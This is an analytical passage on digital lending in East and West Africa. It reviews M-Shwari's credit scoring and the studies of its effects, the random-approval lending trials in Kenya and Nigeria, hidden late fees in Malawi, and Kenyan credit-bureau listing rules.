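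A lender that penalised every behaviour people can change would discourage changes that help people repay as well as changes that only raise their scores. To tell the two apart, it needs to know whether people who change a behaviour because of the score also repay more often. It could tell a random group of customers that savings count towards their limit, then compare their savings and later repayment with those of customers it had not told. The Nairobi experiment couldn't test this because it involved no loans and its features didn't include mobile money.

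A score that rewards saving can hurt customers even when the savings are real, if it makes them afraid to spend the money. Say the trader has KSh 2,000 in her account when her child needs treatment costing KSh 2,000. If withdrawing the money would lower her limit, she may borrow instead. At M-Shwari's fee of 7.5%, she then pays KSh 150 to borrow a sum she already had. The lender earns the fee and still sees a healthy balance, so a lender concerned only with profit has little reason to prevent this waste. The 2020 version makes the same point about effort spent on gaming. The method lets the lender count customers' wasted money and effort when choosing the weights, but doesn't require it.

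Many households in trouble won't have that choice, because they need every shilling. In the quadratic model, this means that c, the cost of keeping extra money in the account, rises during a shock. Suppose a balance has a weight of 1 in the score and a trader's c is normally 1, so she keeps one unit above her natural level. Then she falls ill. Her natural balance drops by one unit and c rises to 4, so she can keep only a quarter of a unit extra. Her balance falls by 1.75 units, 1 from the illness itself and 0.75 because she keeps less extra money to raise her score.

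Gifts from relatives can make a household look better off during a shock, but a score that rewards high balances may have the opposite effect and exaggerate the household's trouble. A borrower's credit limit then falls when she most needs to borrow, although she may be as reliable as before and need only a few weeks to recover.

The robust method would not necessarily protect her. Björkegren and colleagues explain that it tends to give more weight to a behaviour when the people who can change it more easily also have better outcomes. If customers with spare money can easily keep a high balance and also usually repay, the method may give balances more weight than it would if the ability to keep a high balance were unrelated to repayment. That could improve the lender's predictions but put households under strain at a greater disadvantage.

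A lender could instead score a customer on her highest balance over the past six months, so that she could spend her savings in an emergency without immediately losing her credit limit. The lender would then react more slowly when a customer's finances really had collapsed, and would have to accept some extra defaults.

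## M-Shwari in Kenya: borrowing when a shock hits

A small loan can pay for medicine when illness has used up a trader's savings, if she still qualifies. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from M-Shwari. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) compared customers whose scores were just high enough for a loan with customers who had just missed. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut their spending after a shock. But if people borrow because something has just gone wrong, their scores are based on data from before their situation changed.

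### A first score built on airtime debts

M-Shwari opened on 27 November 2012 and had 3.5 million customers in its first six months, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The Commercial Bank of Africa, now part of NCBA, makes the loans and bears the losses. Safaricom supplies customers' phone and M-Pesa records and puts M-Shwari on the M-Pesa menu, and the two companies share the revenue. *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay 2015) reports that only one of 15 low-income customers interviewed in 2014 knew that the bank was involved.

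First loans range from KSh 100 to KSh 10,000. The fee is 7.5% whether a customer repays after three days or 30, which comes to about 90% a year on a 30-day loan. If a loan is still unpaid after two months, the bank takes what it can from the customer's M-Shwari savings, and Safaricom stops advancing her airtime. Unlike Kutchova in Malawi, the bank can't take money from her mobile money account without her consent.

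At launch, nobody had ever repaid an M-Shwari loan, so the bank used repayment of airtime advances as a proxy. The advances came from Okoa Jahazi, a Safaricom service that lends small amounts of airtime to customers who have run out. The bank looked for patterns in airtime purchases, M-Pesa use and time as a Safaricom customer that predicted who repaid the advances, then used the same patterns to score people who wanted cash loans.

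In the first few months, 6.1% of M-Shwari lending went bad by the bank's 90-day measure. Once the bank had enough repayment data of its own, it built a second scorecard. Cook and McKay say this scorecard reduced bad loans by "2.0 percent", presumably meaning percentage points. By December 2014 the bad share had fallen to 2.2%. Safaricom's call centre was also phoning borrowers about due dates, which may explain some of the fall.

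The bank also addressed selective labels through an experiment nicknamed Toboa, Swahili for "breakthrough", which tested a new scorecard on poor customers whom the existing one would have rejected. As a group, they were twice as risky as other customers. But the bank used extra indicators to identify a safer subset, which allowed it to offer credit to another million people.

### A score fixed on the first day

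M-Shwari scores customers as soon as they open an account, using their records from the previous six months. One input is the number of days on which a customer had less than KSh 2 of airtime. People near the cut-off in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study averaged 104 such days out of about 180.

Their M-Pesa inflows averaged KSh 4,047 over the six months. In later interviews, people from the same group reported that their households had saved an average of KSh 7,512 in the previous month alone. The second figure dates from well over a year after the first and covers the whole household, but M-Pesa records evidently captured only a small part of these households' money.

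Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026) report in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* that the bank never updates the initial score. It does raise a customer's credit limit when she saves or repays, and cuts it to zero if she defaults. GSMA wrote in M-Shwari's first year that later scores depended on M-Shwari use, which may refer to these limits. If a woman opens an account in January and first borrows in November, the bank therefore bases its decision on the previous year's phone records, adjusted only for her M-Shwari use since then.

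### Comparing customers on either side of the cut-off

Customers with scores above zero could borrow at once, and everyone else started with a credit limit of zero. Customers never learn their scores, so they could hardly manipulate them to get just above the cut-off. People who scored 1 should therefore resemble people who scored 0 in everything except access to a loan. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this for airtime purchases, M-Pesa use, education, land and other traits, and found no jump at the cut-off.

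About 1.1 million people opened accounts between January and March 2015, of whom 156,000 had scores within ten points of the cut-off. The bank drew 6,000 of these at random. Interviewers reached 4,136 by phone between September 2016 and January 2017, with almost the same response rate on both sides. The researchers then estimated

Yᵢ = α + βDᵢ + γ₁Xᵢ + γ₂XᵢDᵢ + eᵢ

Here Yᵢ is an outcome for customer i, Xᵢ is the customer's score minus the cut-off, and Dᵢ is 1 for customers above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The γ terms fit a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off, α is the height at the cut-off of the line for customers below it, and eᵢ is the part of the outcome the lines don't explain. β is the effect of qualifying, measured as the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

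People below the cut-off could still qualify later by saving with M-Shwari, so the study compares immediate access with delayed access. In the survey, 34% of those above the cut-off had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 21% of those below. People usually quote the 34% as the take-up figure, but the bank's records suggest that more people borrowed. In those records, about 30% of people below the cut-off and 54% of those above it took a loan within 18 months. Some survey respondents may have forgotten a loan of a few dollars or preferred not to mention it.

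The loans in this group were small, averaging KSh 480 ($4.80). Cook and McKay give an average of KSh 1,280 for M-Shwari as a whole. The Nairobi experiment on gaming used $4.80 as the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, but that figure seems to describe customers who only just qualified.

### What qualifying changed

The table shows the effect of qualifying, first for everyone within about ten points of the cut-off and then for those within about five. Every row except the first covers only the 90% of sampled households that had suffered a shock in the previous six months.

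| Outcome | Share below the cut-off | Effect, wider band | Effect, narrower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had any loan, from any source | 46% | +10.6 points | +11.9 points |
| Cut any spending because of a shock | 68% | −6.3 | −5.2 |
| Went without medical care | 30% | −4.9 | −8.1 |
| Went without meals | 45% | −4.5 | −9.5 |
| Took a child out of school | 43% | +0.6 | +8.0 |
| Sold assets | 24% | +2.9 | +0.2 |
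| Spent anything on education | 77% | +5.8 | +5.9 |

Qualifying did not detectably change total consumption, food consumption, savings or the value of what households owned. People who qualified also borrowed no less from banks, savings groups or relatives, so M-Shwari added to their other borrowing instead of replacing it. The effects on medical care, meals, schooling and education spending could all be due to chance once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

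The main result, a fall of 6.3 points in the share of households cutting any spending, is imprecise. Its standard error is 3.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. In the narrower band the estimate is similar, at 5.2 points, but it is no longer distinguishable from zero, mainly because the sample is half the size.

Across everyone surveyed, 63.3% of people above the cut-off cut spending, nearly the same as the 62.8% below it. This doesn't contradict the 6.3-point result, which measures the gap at the cut-off rather than the gap between averages. But it means that, on at least one side of the cut-off, people with higher scores were more likely to cut spending. The result therefore depends heavily on how well straight lines describe that pattern, which is another reason for caution.

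The effect is also large for such small loans. Qualifying raised the share of people who ever borrowed by 24 percentage points in the bank's records. If only those extra borrowers benefited, their chance of cutting spending fell by about 26 points (6.3 / 0.24), although qualifying added only about KSh 1,000 of borrowing per person over 18 months. Small sums can matter this much. Cook and McKay retell a case from the financial diaries in which a man could pay for transport and a hospital consultation but not for the KSh 500 of drugs he was prescribed. People may also spend their own reserves more freely when they know they can borrow. If neither explanation accounts for the effect, the estimate is probably somewhat too high.

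Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the loans helped particularly with health shocks and deaths, but the health finding looks doubtful. It rests on a column labelled "disease", which probably means crop disease, because the survey asked about that separately from illness in the household and the table has another column for illness. The illness column shows almost no extra benefit, so the loans seem to have helped with illness about as much as with other shocks.

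The headline figures have not changed since 2019. The journal version, *Fintech and household resilience to shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021), reports the same 34% take-up. The abstract of Bharadwaj and colleagues' working paper, last revised in June 2026, still gives 34% and 6.3 points.

### People far from the cut-off, and people who default

The study covers a band of scores near the cut-off that held about 15% of new accounts. Its results don't show how M-Shwari affects a salaried clerk with a much higher limit, or what would happen if the bank lent to people far below the cut-off. In a separate sample from 2016, customers across all scores borrowed KSh 8,266 on average in just over a year, compared with KSh 3,217 near the cut-off. Larger loans could bring larger benefits or heavier debts.

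The comparison also doesn't show what happens to people who default, though a default can have lasting consequences through the credit bureau. Among customers below the cut-off who eventually borrowed, 6.6% defaulted on their first loan, and the rate just above was about the same. If 54% of the roughly 2,070 people surveyed above the cut-off borrowed and 7% of those defaulted, the survey included fewer than 80 defaulters from that group. Their households could be considerably worse off without much affecting the average. A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because whatever made them default, such as a lost job, also harms them directly, and the cut-off can't separate the two effects when it determines only who may borrow.

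The default rate is very close to M-Shwari's break-even rate of 7.0% (before late fees, running costs and Safaricom's share of the revenue), which suggests that the bank set its cut-off sensibly.

### When people apply

The study shows that access to credit helped households that had suffered a shock, but not that the shock made them borrow. The survey covered shocks over six months and loans over two years, and it didn't match their dates. The link between when someone applies for a loan and how risky that loan is is therefore an inference, although a reasonable one.

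Suppose that in an ordinary month 10% of customers suffer a shock, and that 50% of those customers apply for a loan, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 15% of borrowers who suffered a shock default, compared with 4% of other borrowers. Now suppose that a drought raises the share of customers with a shock to 30%, while the application and default rates for each group stay the same.

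| | Ordinary month | Drought month |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a shock | 10% | 30% |
| Applicants with a shock | 22% | 52% |
| Defaults if the lender accepts everyone who applies | 6.4% | 9.7% |

A model trained on ordinary months predicts the 6.4% correctly because its labels come from people who chose to apply, so the training data already reflects the usual mix of reasons for borrowing. In the drought month, the scores stay the same because they depend on older records, but defaults rise well past the break-even rate. The bank's first scorecard had a similar weakness even in normal times, because people who run out of airtime may differ from people who need cash for a hospital.

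Borrowers' own accounts only moderately support the idea that shocks prompt digital loans. In a 2014 survey that Cook and McKay cite, 35% of 52 M-Shwari borrowers mainly wanted to cover short-term ups and downs in cash flow, and 8% wanted to pay medical fees. Gubbins and Totolo found in a 2017 national phone survey that non-medical emergencies were among the rarest uses of digital loans, while business, farming and day-to-day needs were the most common. More recently, Business Daily reported that Kenyans were increasingly taking digital loans for food and school fees.

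These answers may understate the role of shocks. A mother who spends her cash on a clinic and then borrows for school fees will probably say the loan was for the fees. But people also have other ways to cope. The Central Bank of Kenya's 2024 survey found that most people met financial needs by finding extra work, cutting expenses or using informal arrangements, and that they were relying less on formal finance than before.

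The evidence is firmer that the mix of borrowers can change while their scores stay fixed. In September 2016 Kenya capped interest on bank loans, but the cap didn't apply to M-Shwari because the bank had registered its charge as a "facilitation fee". A competing bank's rate on digital loans fell from 6% a month to 1.1%. Narayanan and colleagues found that customers with high scores then borrowed less from M-Shwari, while those with low scores borrowed more and saved more to raise their limits. M-Shwari's pool of borrowers became riskier even though it screened them the same way. A law caused this change, not a household shock, and the study doesn't report whether defaults rose.

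A lender could treat an unusual request as a warning, for example when a customer who has not borrowed for a year asks for her full limit. This would be hard to use near M-Shwari's cut-off, where almost everybody borrowed the full limit. It would also mean refusing people when a loan is most likely to keep them from going without medicine. Fresh phone records might not help either. Gifts from relatives can make a household in trouble look prosperous in those records, though they don't raise M-Shwari's old score.

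Giving such borrowers more time might work better than refusing them. About a quarter of digital borrowers in Gubbins and Totolo's survey thought the repayment period was too short. Cook and McKay also point out that M-Shwari allows only one loan at a time, so a trader who has already borrowed for stock can't borrow again when her son falls ill.

### Why borrowers say they pay late

About half of the digital borrowers in the 2017 survey had paid a loan late, and 12.5% admitted to defaulting. The true default rate is probably higher, because people are often ashamed to admit it. Those who had paid late most often gave these reasons:

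| Reason for paying late | Share |
|---|---|
| Business had gone badly | 21% |
| Lost a job or source of income | 19% |
| Had not planned well enough | 17% |
| Needed the money for something more important | 16% |

Poor business and lost income together account for 40% of the answers. Emergencies are not among the four main reasons, though some may be counted in the last row, since a hospital bill is more important than a phone loan. Urban men most often mentioned losing a job, and rural men most often blamed their own poor planning.

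These are reasons for paying late, and people who never repay may have different ones. The Standard's *Shopkeepers hardest hit by defaulters mobile loan app follows* describes a survey in which poor business was again a major reason for defaulting on mobile loans, along with high interest and not understanding the terms. Unexpected emergencies came up as a reason for not repaying shopkeepers.

National trends also suggest that shocks are only part of the explanation. The share of adults reporting a shock fell from 67.1% in 2021 to 43.9% in 2024, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's survey. Over the same period, the share of borrowers who had defaulted completely rose from 10.7% to 16.6% (Wangari, 2024, *Loan defaulting on rise, report*). The default figures cover every kind of loan. Their rise may reflect looser lending or heavier debts, and shocks could still explain many individual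 defaults.

A default cuts an M-Shwari customer's limit to zero, whatever the reason. A trader who defaults because her stall burned down loses her limit just like a man who forgot the due date, although she may be a good customer again once she has new stock.

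## Trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Malawi: what repayment leaves out

Repayment records show whether a borrower repaid a loan, but not whether the loan helped the borrower. If the people who repay most reliably are not those a loan helps most, a lender with an excellent repayment model could still choose the wrong borrowers. To find out, someone has to lend to people the model would reject and then ask how they are doing.

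### Tala's lottery among rejected applicants

In April 2018 the app lender Tala began approving a few Kenyan applicants whom it would normally have rejected because of their credit scores. A random number generator picked them, and Tala didn't tell them. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, analysed the results without naming the lender, but the researchers identify it as Tala in an opinion piece, Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?*

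Random approval solves the problem of selective labels. If a lender approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, their default rate is a fair estimate for the whole rejected group. If it approves one in 50 of them, it can count each of those loans 50 times when it retrains its model, so that the training data represent everyone who applied.

Lending to rejected applicants to test the model has a modest cost. The loans in the study averaged KSh 3,675 and carried 15% interest over about 27 days. If the lender loses everything on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of 13%. Suppose it makes 400 such loans and 20% of them default. It loses about KSh 118,000 and gets an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, enough to confirm that the rejected applicants are unprofitable as a group. If only 8% default, it earns about KSh 85,000 and learns that it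 has been turning away good customers. The test is therefore expensive only if the model was right to reject the group. A lender that repeated the test every month could also detect drift among people below the cut-off, whom it otherwise can't monitor.

Borrowers bear some of the risk of random approval. Tala reported defaulters to credit bureaus until April 2020, so a woman it would normally have refused could have got a bad credit record because of an experiment she knew nothing about. A lender can avoid this by not reporting defaults on randomly approved loans.

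### Better off, according to their phones

To measure whether the loans helped, Chen and colleagues compared people's circumstances at two applications, on average 158 days apart. They matched each person Tala had approved at random with a rejected applicant who had a similar score and had applied at about the same times. This gave them 5,023 pairs, made up of 5,023 approved borrowers and 4,352 rejected applicants, some of whom were used in more than one pair. With two applications per person in each pair, the comparison covered 20,092 applications. In *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*, Ngugi (2025) reports this figure as the number of borrowers, which is more than twice the real number of people.

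This comparison covers only people who applied again, so the researchers ran a second one using data the app collected every month. They followed 10,155 pairs for an average of 235 days.

| Measure | Source | Gain over rejected applicants | Gain in the monthly app data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum of money in incoming texts | Phone | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Average M-Pesa balance | Phone | 8.2% | 4.4% |
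| Phone towers passed in 30 days | Phone | 63.6% | 39.1% |
| Cities visited in 30 days | Phone | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Number of texts | Phone | 26.8% | – |
| Number of contacts | Phone | 2.9% | – |
| Share of contacts who repaid Tala on time | Phone | 5.6% | – |
| Monthly income | Borrower's report | 20.8% | – |
| Has a job or is self-employed | Borrower's report | 23.5% | – |

Tala describes this as the first research to show that phone data can "objectively measure financial health". The measurements may be objective, but it is much less clear that they reflect financial health. Seven of the nine are the kind of data that lenders use for scoring, and all of them could rise for bad reasons. Someone who repays one app by borrowing from another gets more texts about money, and someone who visits their mother in a distant hospital passes more phone towers. In Togo, phone-based predictions missed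 a gain in food security that a survey had found, so there is little reason to treat a rise in phone activity as proof of a better life.

The two self-reported results are more meaningful, but they come from loan applications, where people have a reason to exaggerate. Both groups had that reason, which limits the bias when comparing them. The gain in income is still surprisingly large. Average monthly income in the sample was KSh 28,490, so a 20.8% gain is about KSh 5,900 a month. That is more than the average loan, which borrowers had to repay with interest in four weeks.

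The comparison also loses much of the benefit of the lottery. Tala doesn't let people apply again until they have repaid, so the main sample contains no one who had defaulted. Rejected applicants dropped out of the comparison once Tala gave them a loan, which would tend to remove people whose finances had improved. Both rules make the approved group look better, and matching people on their original scores can't correct for what happened to them afterwards. The share of rejected applicants with work fell between their two applications. This may be because they couldn't get credit, or because people who keep applying after a refusal are often those whose circumstances are getting worse.

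The monthly app data are better in this respect because a defaulter can stay in the sample. But they cover only four of the phone measures, and anyone who deletes the app drops out of the sample. A person who owes Tala money might well delete it.

Chen and colleagues report that 5% of the lender's loans remain unpaid a year after the due date, but this figure covers its whole portfolio. They do not appear to give a separate rate for the people approved at random, which a lender would need to judge its cut-off. One of the researchers, Jung Koo Kang, told Ngugi that the usual cut-offs may be too conservative in emerging markets. That could be true, but the study can't establish it because it leaves out defaulters.

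Chen, Kang and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title in *The Accounting Review*. It suggests that Tala's model had rejected many people who could repay and who then did fairly well. The size of the benefit is doubtful, and the main comparison can't show what the loans did to those who failed to repay.

### Nigeria: less depression, but no measurable gain in income

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) also studied random approval but interviewed people whether or not they had applied again. The lender was an app in Nigeria, which Robinson and colleagues identify as Branch. The trial enrolled 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. Half were offered a loan whatever their credit score, unless they failed a fraud check, and the other half had to meet the usual cut-off. The lender also randomized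 the size of the first offer, from about $3 to $36.

About three months later the researchers interviewed people by phone. The final sample was 1,618 people, only 3% of those in the trial. It excluded people who never received a credit score, which removed 31% of those interviewed in the automatic-approval group but 13% in the other group. Random assignment shouldn't produce such a gap. The two groups still looked alike in age, education and other traits, and the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences in who took part, but some caution is sensible.

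For applicants below the cut-off, automatic approval had these effects:

- They borrowed about $30 more from the app and less from friends and family.
- Their subjective well-being, an index of life satisfaction and depression, rose by 0.28 standard deviations. This would move somebody from the middle of the distribution to about the 61st percentile.
- Their ability to cope with shocks did not change detectably, and neither did their income, spending, savings or overall financial health.

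Most of the gain in well-being came from lower scores on a standard depression questionnaire. The effect is large for $30. The researchers cite an average of about 0.1 standard deviations for cash transfers worth many times more. They suggest that it matters to get money when one needs it, and that knowing one can borrow again may be reassuring. But borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the money at the time of the interviews, so they may have felt some of the relief before they had to repay. Being offered a larger loan made no detectable difference.

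The Nigerian trial found no effect on income, but this doesn't contradict the Tala study, because the trial could easily have missed a gain of 20%. It recorded income in five wide brackets, and its estimate for spending is compatible with anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 65%.

Seven per cent of the loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, because people borrowed repeatedly. A default ends a customer's access to credit, so the figures imply an average of a little over three loans per borrower. A lender that reported the share of loans in default would give a very different impression from a consumer group that reported the share of borrowers who defaulted.

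The app charged no late fee. About 86% of those interviewed called the terms fair, and 94% said they did not regret borrowing. The researchers did not test whether people knew the terms.

Among applicants below the cut-off, those with the lowest scores seemed to gain the most well-being. If this held up, a repayment model would rank the people who benefit most last. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and chance could explain the result. The trial also can't show how much applicants above the cut-off gained, because the lender approved them in both groups.

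### Malawi: a lender that profits from late payment

Kutchova is a loan that customers of Airtel, Malawi's largest phone company, take out through their mobile money accounts. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) compared people just above and just below the score needed to qualify, using phone interviews with about 4,000 customers. Most of those who qualified could borrow only 1,000 kwacha, or $1.40.

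Qualifying for a loan raised the share of people satisfied with their financial well-being by 12 percentage points, from 55%. It had no detectable effect on savings, debts or an index of financial security, and almost nobody used the loans to cope with a shock. There is reason to doubt the rise in satisfaction, because only about a third of those who qualified borrowed, and they borrowed less than $6 each over nine months. If the loans helped only the borrowers, the share of borrowers who were satisfied must have risen by more than 30 points.

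According to the repayment records, borrowers repaid 38% of loans on time, 47% in full but late, 4% in part and 11% not at all. Robinson and colleagues' review describes a 12.5% late fee that the lender could charge three times, but the loan records show one late fee of 12.5% and a second of 10% after another 15 days. Including the 10% basic fee, the most anyone paid was 32.5%. Borrowers owed that maximum on 27% of loans.

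Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5%. Even the researchers learned the true figure only when they received the loan data. Customers got a text with the real fee 22 hours before the loan was due. In an earlier version of the study, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021) calculated that the lender would have lost money at the advertised fee.

The lender earned 100 kwacha on a 1,000-kwacha loan repaid on time and 325 kwacha on one repaid more than 15 days late. The scoring company called its output "predicted profitability". The researchers suspect that it predicted repayment instead, but they expect future scores to take late fees into account. A model trained that way would give high scores to people who struggle to pay but eventually do, which may be worse for borrowers than a model that only screens out likely defaulters.

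About a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline were repaid within a day, because the lender took money that was already in the customer's account. These customers could have avoided the 12.5% late fee by sending the money themselves a few hours earlier.

Only 29% of borrowers knew the exact fee, about half knew when the loan was due, and fewer than half knew that a late fee existed. Yet 90% said they liked Kutchova, and only 12% regretted a past loan. These findings make the approval borrowers expressed in Nigeria easier to interpret, because they show that people can be content with a loan whose price they don't know.

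Brailovskaya and colleagues then randomly divided 26,467 eligible customers into four groups and gave one group a 15-minute automated phone lesson on fees, due dates and the risk of default. The lesson improved people's knowledge but made them slightly more eager to borrow. Because they took more loans, the share who defaulted at least once rose from 19.7% to 21.3%. They may have borrowed more because they had thought the loans were even more expensive, or because the lesson, which the researchers wrote before they saw the loan data, gave the late fee as 2.5%.

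The 2021 version also reported that the lesson made people slightly more likely to repay new loans on time, and Robinson and colleagues' review repeats an encouraging result for repayment. The published article (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2024) finds no improvement in timely repayment.

### More repayment without more welfare

In 2022, Robinson and colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit and found only three with solid evidence on borrowers' welfare: the Nigerian study, the Malawian study and the one on M-Shwari. In the M-Shwari study, access to loans made households less likely to cut spending after a shock. The reviewers judged the average effects to be "neither very positive nor very negative". Two years later, Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* reached a similar conclusion, reporting modest gains in well-being and no economic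 gain for the average borrower. None of the causal studies found harm, although descriptive research recorded debt stress, overcharging and abusive collection.

The average effect can be near zero even if the loans helped some people and hurt others. The Tala study reports much larger benefits than the other three, but its sampling method makes it weak evidence against their findings.

In a more recent trial described by Innovations for Poverty Action, a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa sent weekly texts to borrowers who were 90 to 150 days overdue. One group got an ordinary reminder. The lender offered a second group a plan to pay in four weekly instalments, told a third that they could borrow again once they had paid, and sent a fourth both messages.

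The instalment plan worked well for the lender. The share of people who paid anything rose from 16% to 25%, and borrowers were 41% more likely to clear the whole debt. About 80% of those who cleared it took another loan, and those who had been offered the plan repaid about 80% of these new loans. This means many people whom a model would have labelled as defaulters could repay.

Borrowers offered the plan regained access to credit but were otherwise no better off than those who weren't offered it. The message about borrowing again did little to increase repayment and may have increased stress and financial insecurity, possibly by reminding people that they were shut out of credit. A lender that tracked only repayments would have judged the plan a success and missed the message's possible harm.

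### Four applicants and two loans

None of these studies observed both repayment and benefit for each person, but an invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose four people apply to a lender that has KSh 4,000, enough for two loans of KSh 2,000, each with a 10% fee. Assume the best case, in which the lender's model perfectly predicts when each applicant will repay.

- A clerk borrows a week before payday to buy something he could have waited for, and repays early.
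- A cleaner borrows for rent. She repays on the due date by eating less for a week and borrowing from a second app.
- A stallholder buys stock, sells it for KSh 3,200 and repays ten days late.
- A mother pays for her son's treatment, which prevents a hospital bill of KSh 8,000. She loses work while nursing him and never repays.

The household's gain in the table is the value of what the loan bought or prevented, minus all the household's costs from the loan. The cleaner's costs include the second app's fee and the missed meals, and the mother's include KSh 1,000 for losing access to future loans. There are no late fees.

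| Applicant | Repays | Lender's profit (KSh) | Household's gain (KSh) | Total (KSh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Day 20 | +200 | +100 | +300 |
| Cleaner | Day 30 | +200 | −800 | −600 |
| Stallholder | Day 40 | +200 | +1,000 | +1,200 |
| Mother | Never | −2,000 | +7,000 | +5,000 |

If the score is trained to predict repayment by day 30, the lender picks the clerk and the cleaner. Ranked by total benefit, the top two are the mother and the stallholder instead. The mother comes first even after the lender's loss is subtracted from her total.

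### What the lender would reply

A lender would answer that it can't re-lend money that isn't repaid. If it funds the mother and the stallholder, it has KSh 2,200 left, enough for only one borrower next month. It would need the fees from ten repaid loans to cover the mother's default, and the customers who pay those fees are mostly poor too. The lender might add that someone who needs money but can't repay it needs insurance or a grant.

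This is a good answer in the mother's case, but it doesn't justify choosing the cleaner over the stallholder, because both repay in full and earn the lender the same KSh 200. If the lender chose the clerk and the stallholder instead of the clerk and the cleaner, it would earn the same amount and the households would be KSh 1,800 better off.

Robinson and colleagues mention theoretical work by Rolf and others on scores that serve both aims. In its simplest form, such a score is

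profit + λ × household's gain

where λ (lambda) is the weight the lender gives to the borrower's welfare. With λ at zero, the first three applicants tie. Any positive λ, however small, puts the cleaner below the clerk and the stallholder. The mother displaces the clerk only when λ exceeds about 0.32, and a lender that went so far would need somebody to cover its losses. Much of the possible improvement therefore costs the lender nothing, provided it can tell the cleaner from the stallholder.

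That is difficult because nobody can see what would have happened to the cleaner without the loan. Lenders collect repayment data on every loan, but measuring a benefit means interviewing similar people who did and did not get a loan. A lender that already approves some applicants at random has both groups and only needs to phone them, including those who never come back.

Learning which kinds of people gain most would take many interviews. When Björkegren and colleagues compared the effect on unemployed and employed applicants in Nigeria, the standard error of the difference was twice that of their main result. They would have needed about four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the main effect.

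A lottery among rejected applicants also can't show how a loan would affect the cleaner if her score is above the cut-off, as it probably would be. To measure how loans affect its regular customers, a lender would have to refuse some of them at random and give up the fees. It could instead delay some approvals by a week, but this would measure only the effect of getting the money a week sooner.

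## Credit bureau blacklisting in Kenya: small debts, long exclusion

A defaulter whose M-Shwari limit is cut to zero can still try another lender, but a listing at a credit reference bureau makes that much harder. In 2017 TransUnion, one of Kenya's three bureaus, had negative reports on 2.7 million of the 10.6 million borrowers in its records. Gubbins and Totolo report that 400,000 of these, about 15%, were for loans of less than $2.

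The newest official count seems to be from November 2022, when the Central Bank of Kenya's *Credit Repair Framework* reported over 4.2 million mobile borrowers with adverse listings. They owed about KSh 30 billion in total, an average of roughly KSh 7,100 each. The count covers only customers of banks and microfinance banks, because the bureaus had deleted the records of unregulated lenders' customers in 2020.

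### From a late payment to a listing

Suppose a tailor borrows KSh 2,000 from M-Shwari on 1 March and then falls ill. She owes KSh 2,150 on 31 March and about KSh 2,300 after the extension and the second fee. The bank sends text messages warning that it will report her to a credit bureau, and it does so if she still hasn't paid by 29 June, 120 days after she took the loan.

The 120 days match the legal definition of a bad loan. The tailor's payment was due on day 30, and *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020) define a bank loan as non-performing once a payment is 90 days overdue. A microfinance loan becomes non-performing after 30 days, and a savings cooperative can count a loan as delinquent as soon as the due date has passed. Three people with loans from different types of lender may therefore have different records even if each is 45 days late. A scoring team that uses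 the bureau's good or bad status as its label is mixing three definitions of default.

The lender must warn the customer at least 30 days before reporting her, unless their contract allows a shorter period. It can't report a debt of KSh 1,000 or less. The regulations don't specify whether that amount includes fees. If it does, two fees can push an M-Shwari loan of KSh 900 over the limit, to KSh 1,035. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022) records public complaints about listings for under KSh 1,000 that arose from charges on closed accounts.

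### What the next lender sees

The tailor's credit report shows what she has borrowed, what she owes, how she has paid and which lender reported the default. It also gives a credit score, which the bureau bases on her payment record, the type and length of her loans and her total debt.

The report is not allowed to mention her health. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the next lender from learning that she defaulted because she was ill. She can attach a statement of up to 100 words only if she disputes the accuracy of an entry, and her entry is accurate.

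The law forbids lenders to refuse a loan solely because of a credit score, with a penalty of KSh 2 million, and requires them to give their reasons in writing. This protection is limited because a low bureau score can still decide the outcome when a lender combines it with its own score. At one Nairobi bank, the final score is 85% bureau score and 15% the bank's own. If both scores run from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 50, an applicant with a bureau score of 40 fails even with a perfect score from the bank, because 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 100 is 49. The rule also refers only to scores, so it may not cover a refusal based on the listing itself. Gubbins and Totolo found that lenders had often used bureau data as a simple check for red flags, regardless of the rest of the record.

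Say the tailor recovers and pays in full on 1 September. The lender must update her record immediately, and the bureau must do so within two days. But the bureau keeps the default on file for five years after she settles it, even though the debt was five months overdue. If she never pays, the five years never begin, and the regulations give no other end date except after bankruptcy.

Most banks also wanted a clearance certificate from the bureau showing that an applicant had settled her debts. In 2018 the certificate cost KSh 2,200, about 11 times a debt of $2. Since 2020 the first certificate has been free.

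### Debts under the wrong name

Bureaus must be able to search their files by an identity number, such as a national ID, passport or tax number. A phone number identifies people much less reliably, because phone companies reissue abandoned numbers.

Suppose a man throws away a SIM card while he owes a loan app KSh 1,500, and the phone company later sells the number to a student. If the app identifies customers by phone number, it may treat his debt as hers and refuse her a loan. If it then adds her identity number to the account, it could report her to a credit bureau for his default. Lenders may also send warnings electronically, so the 30-day notice meant for him could arrive on her phone, and he would be listed without warning while she received threats about a loan she never took.

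Relatives who share a SIM card can end up with each other's defaults in the same way.

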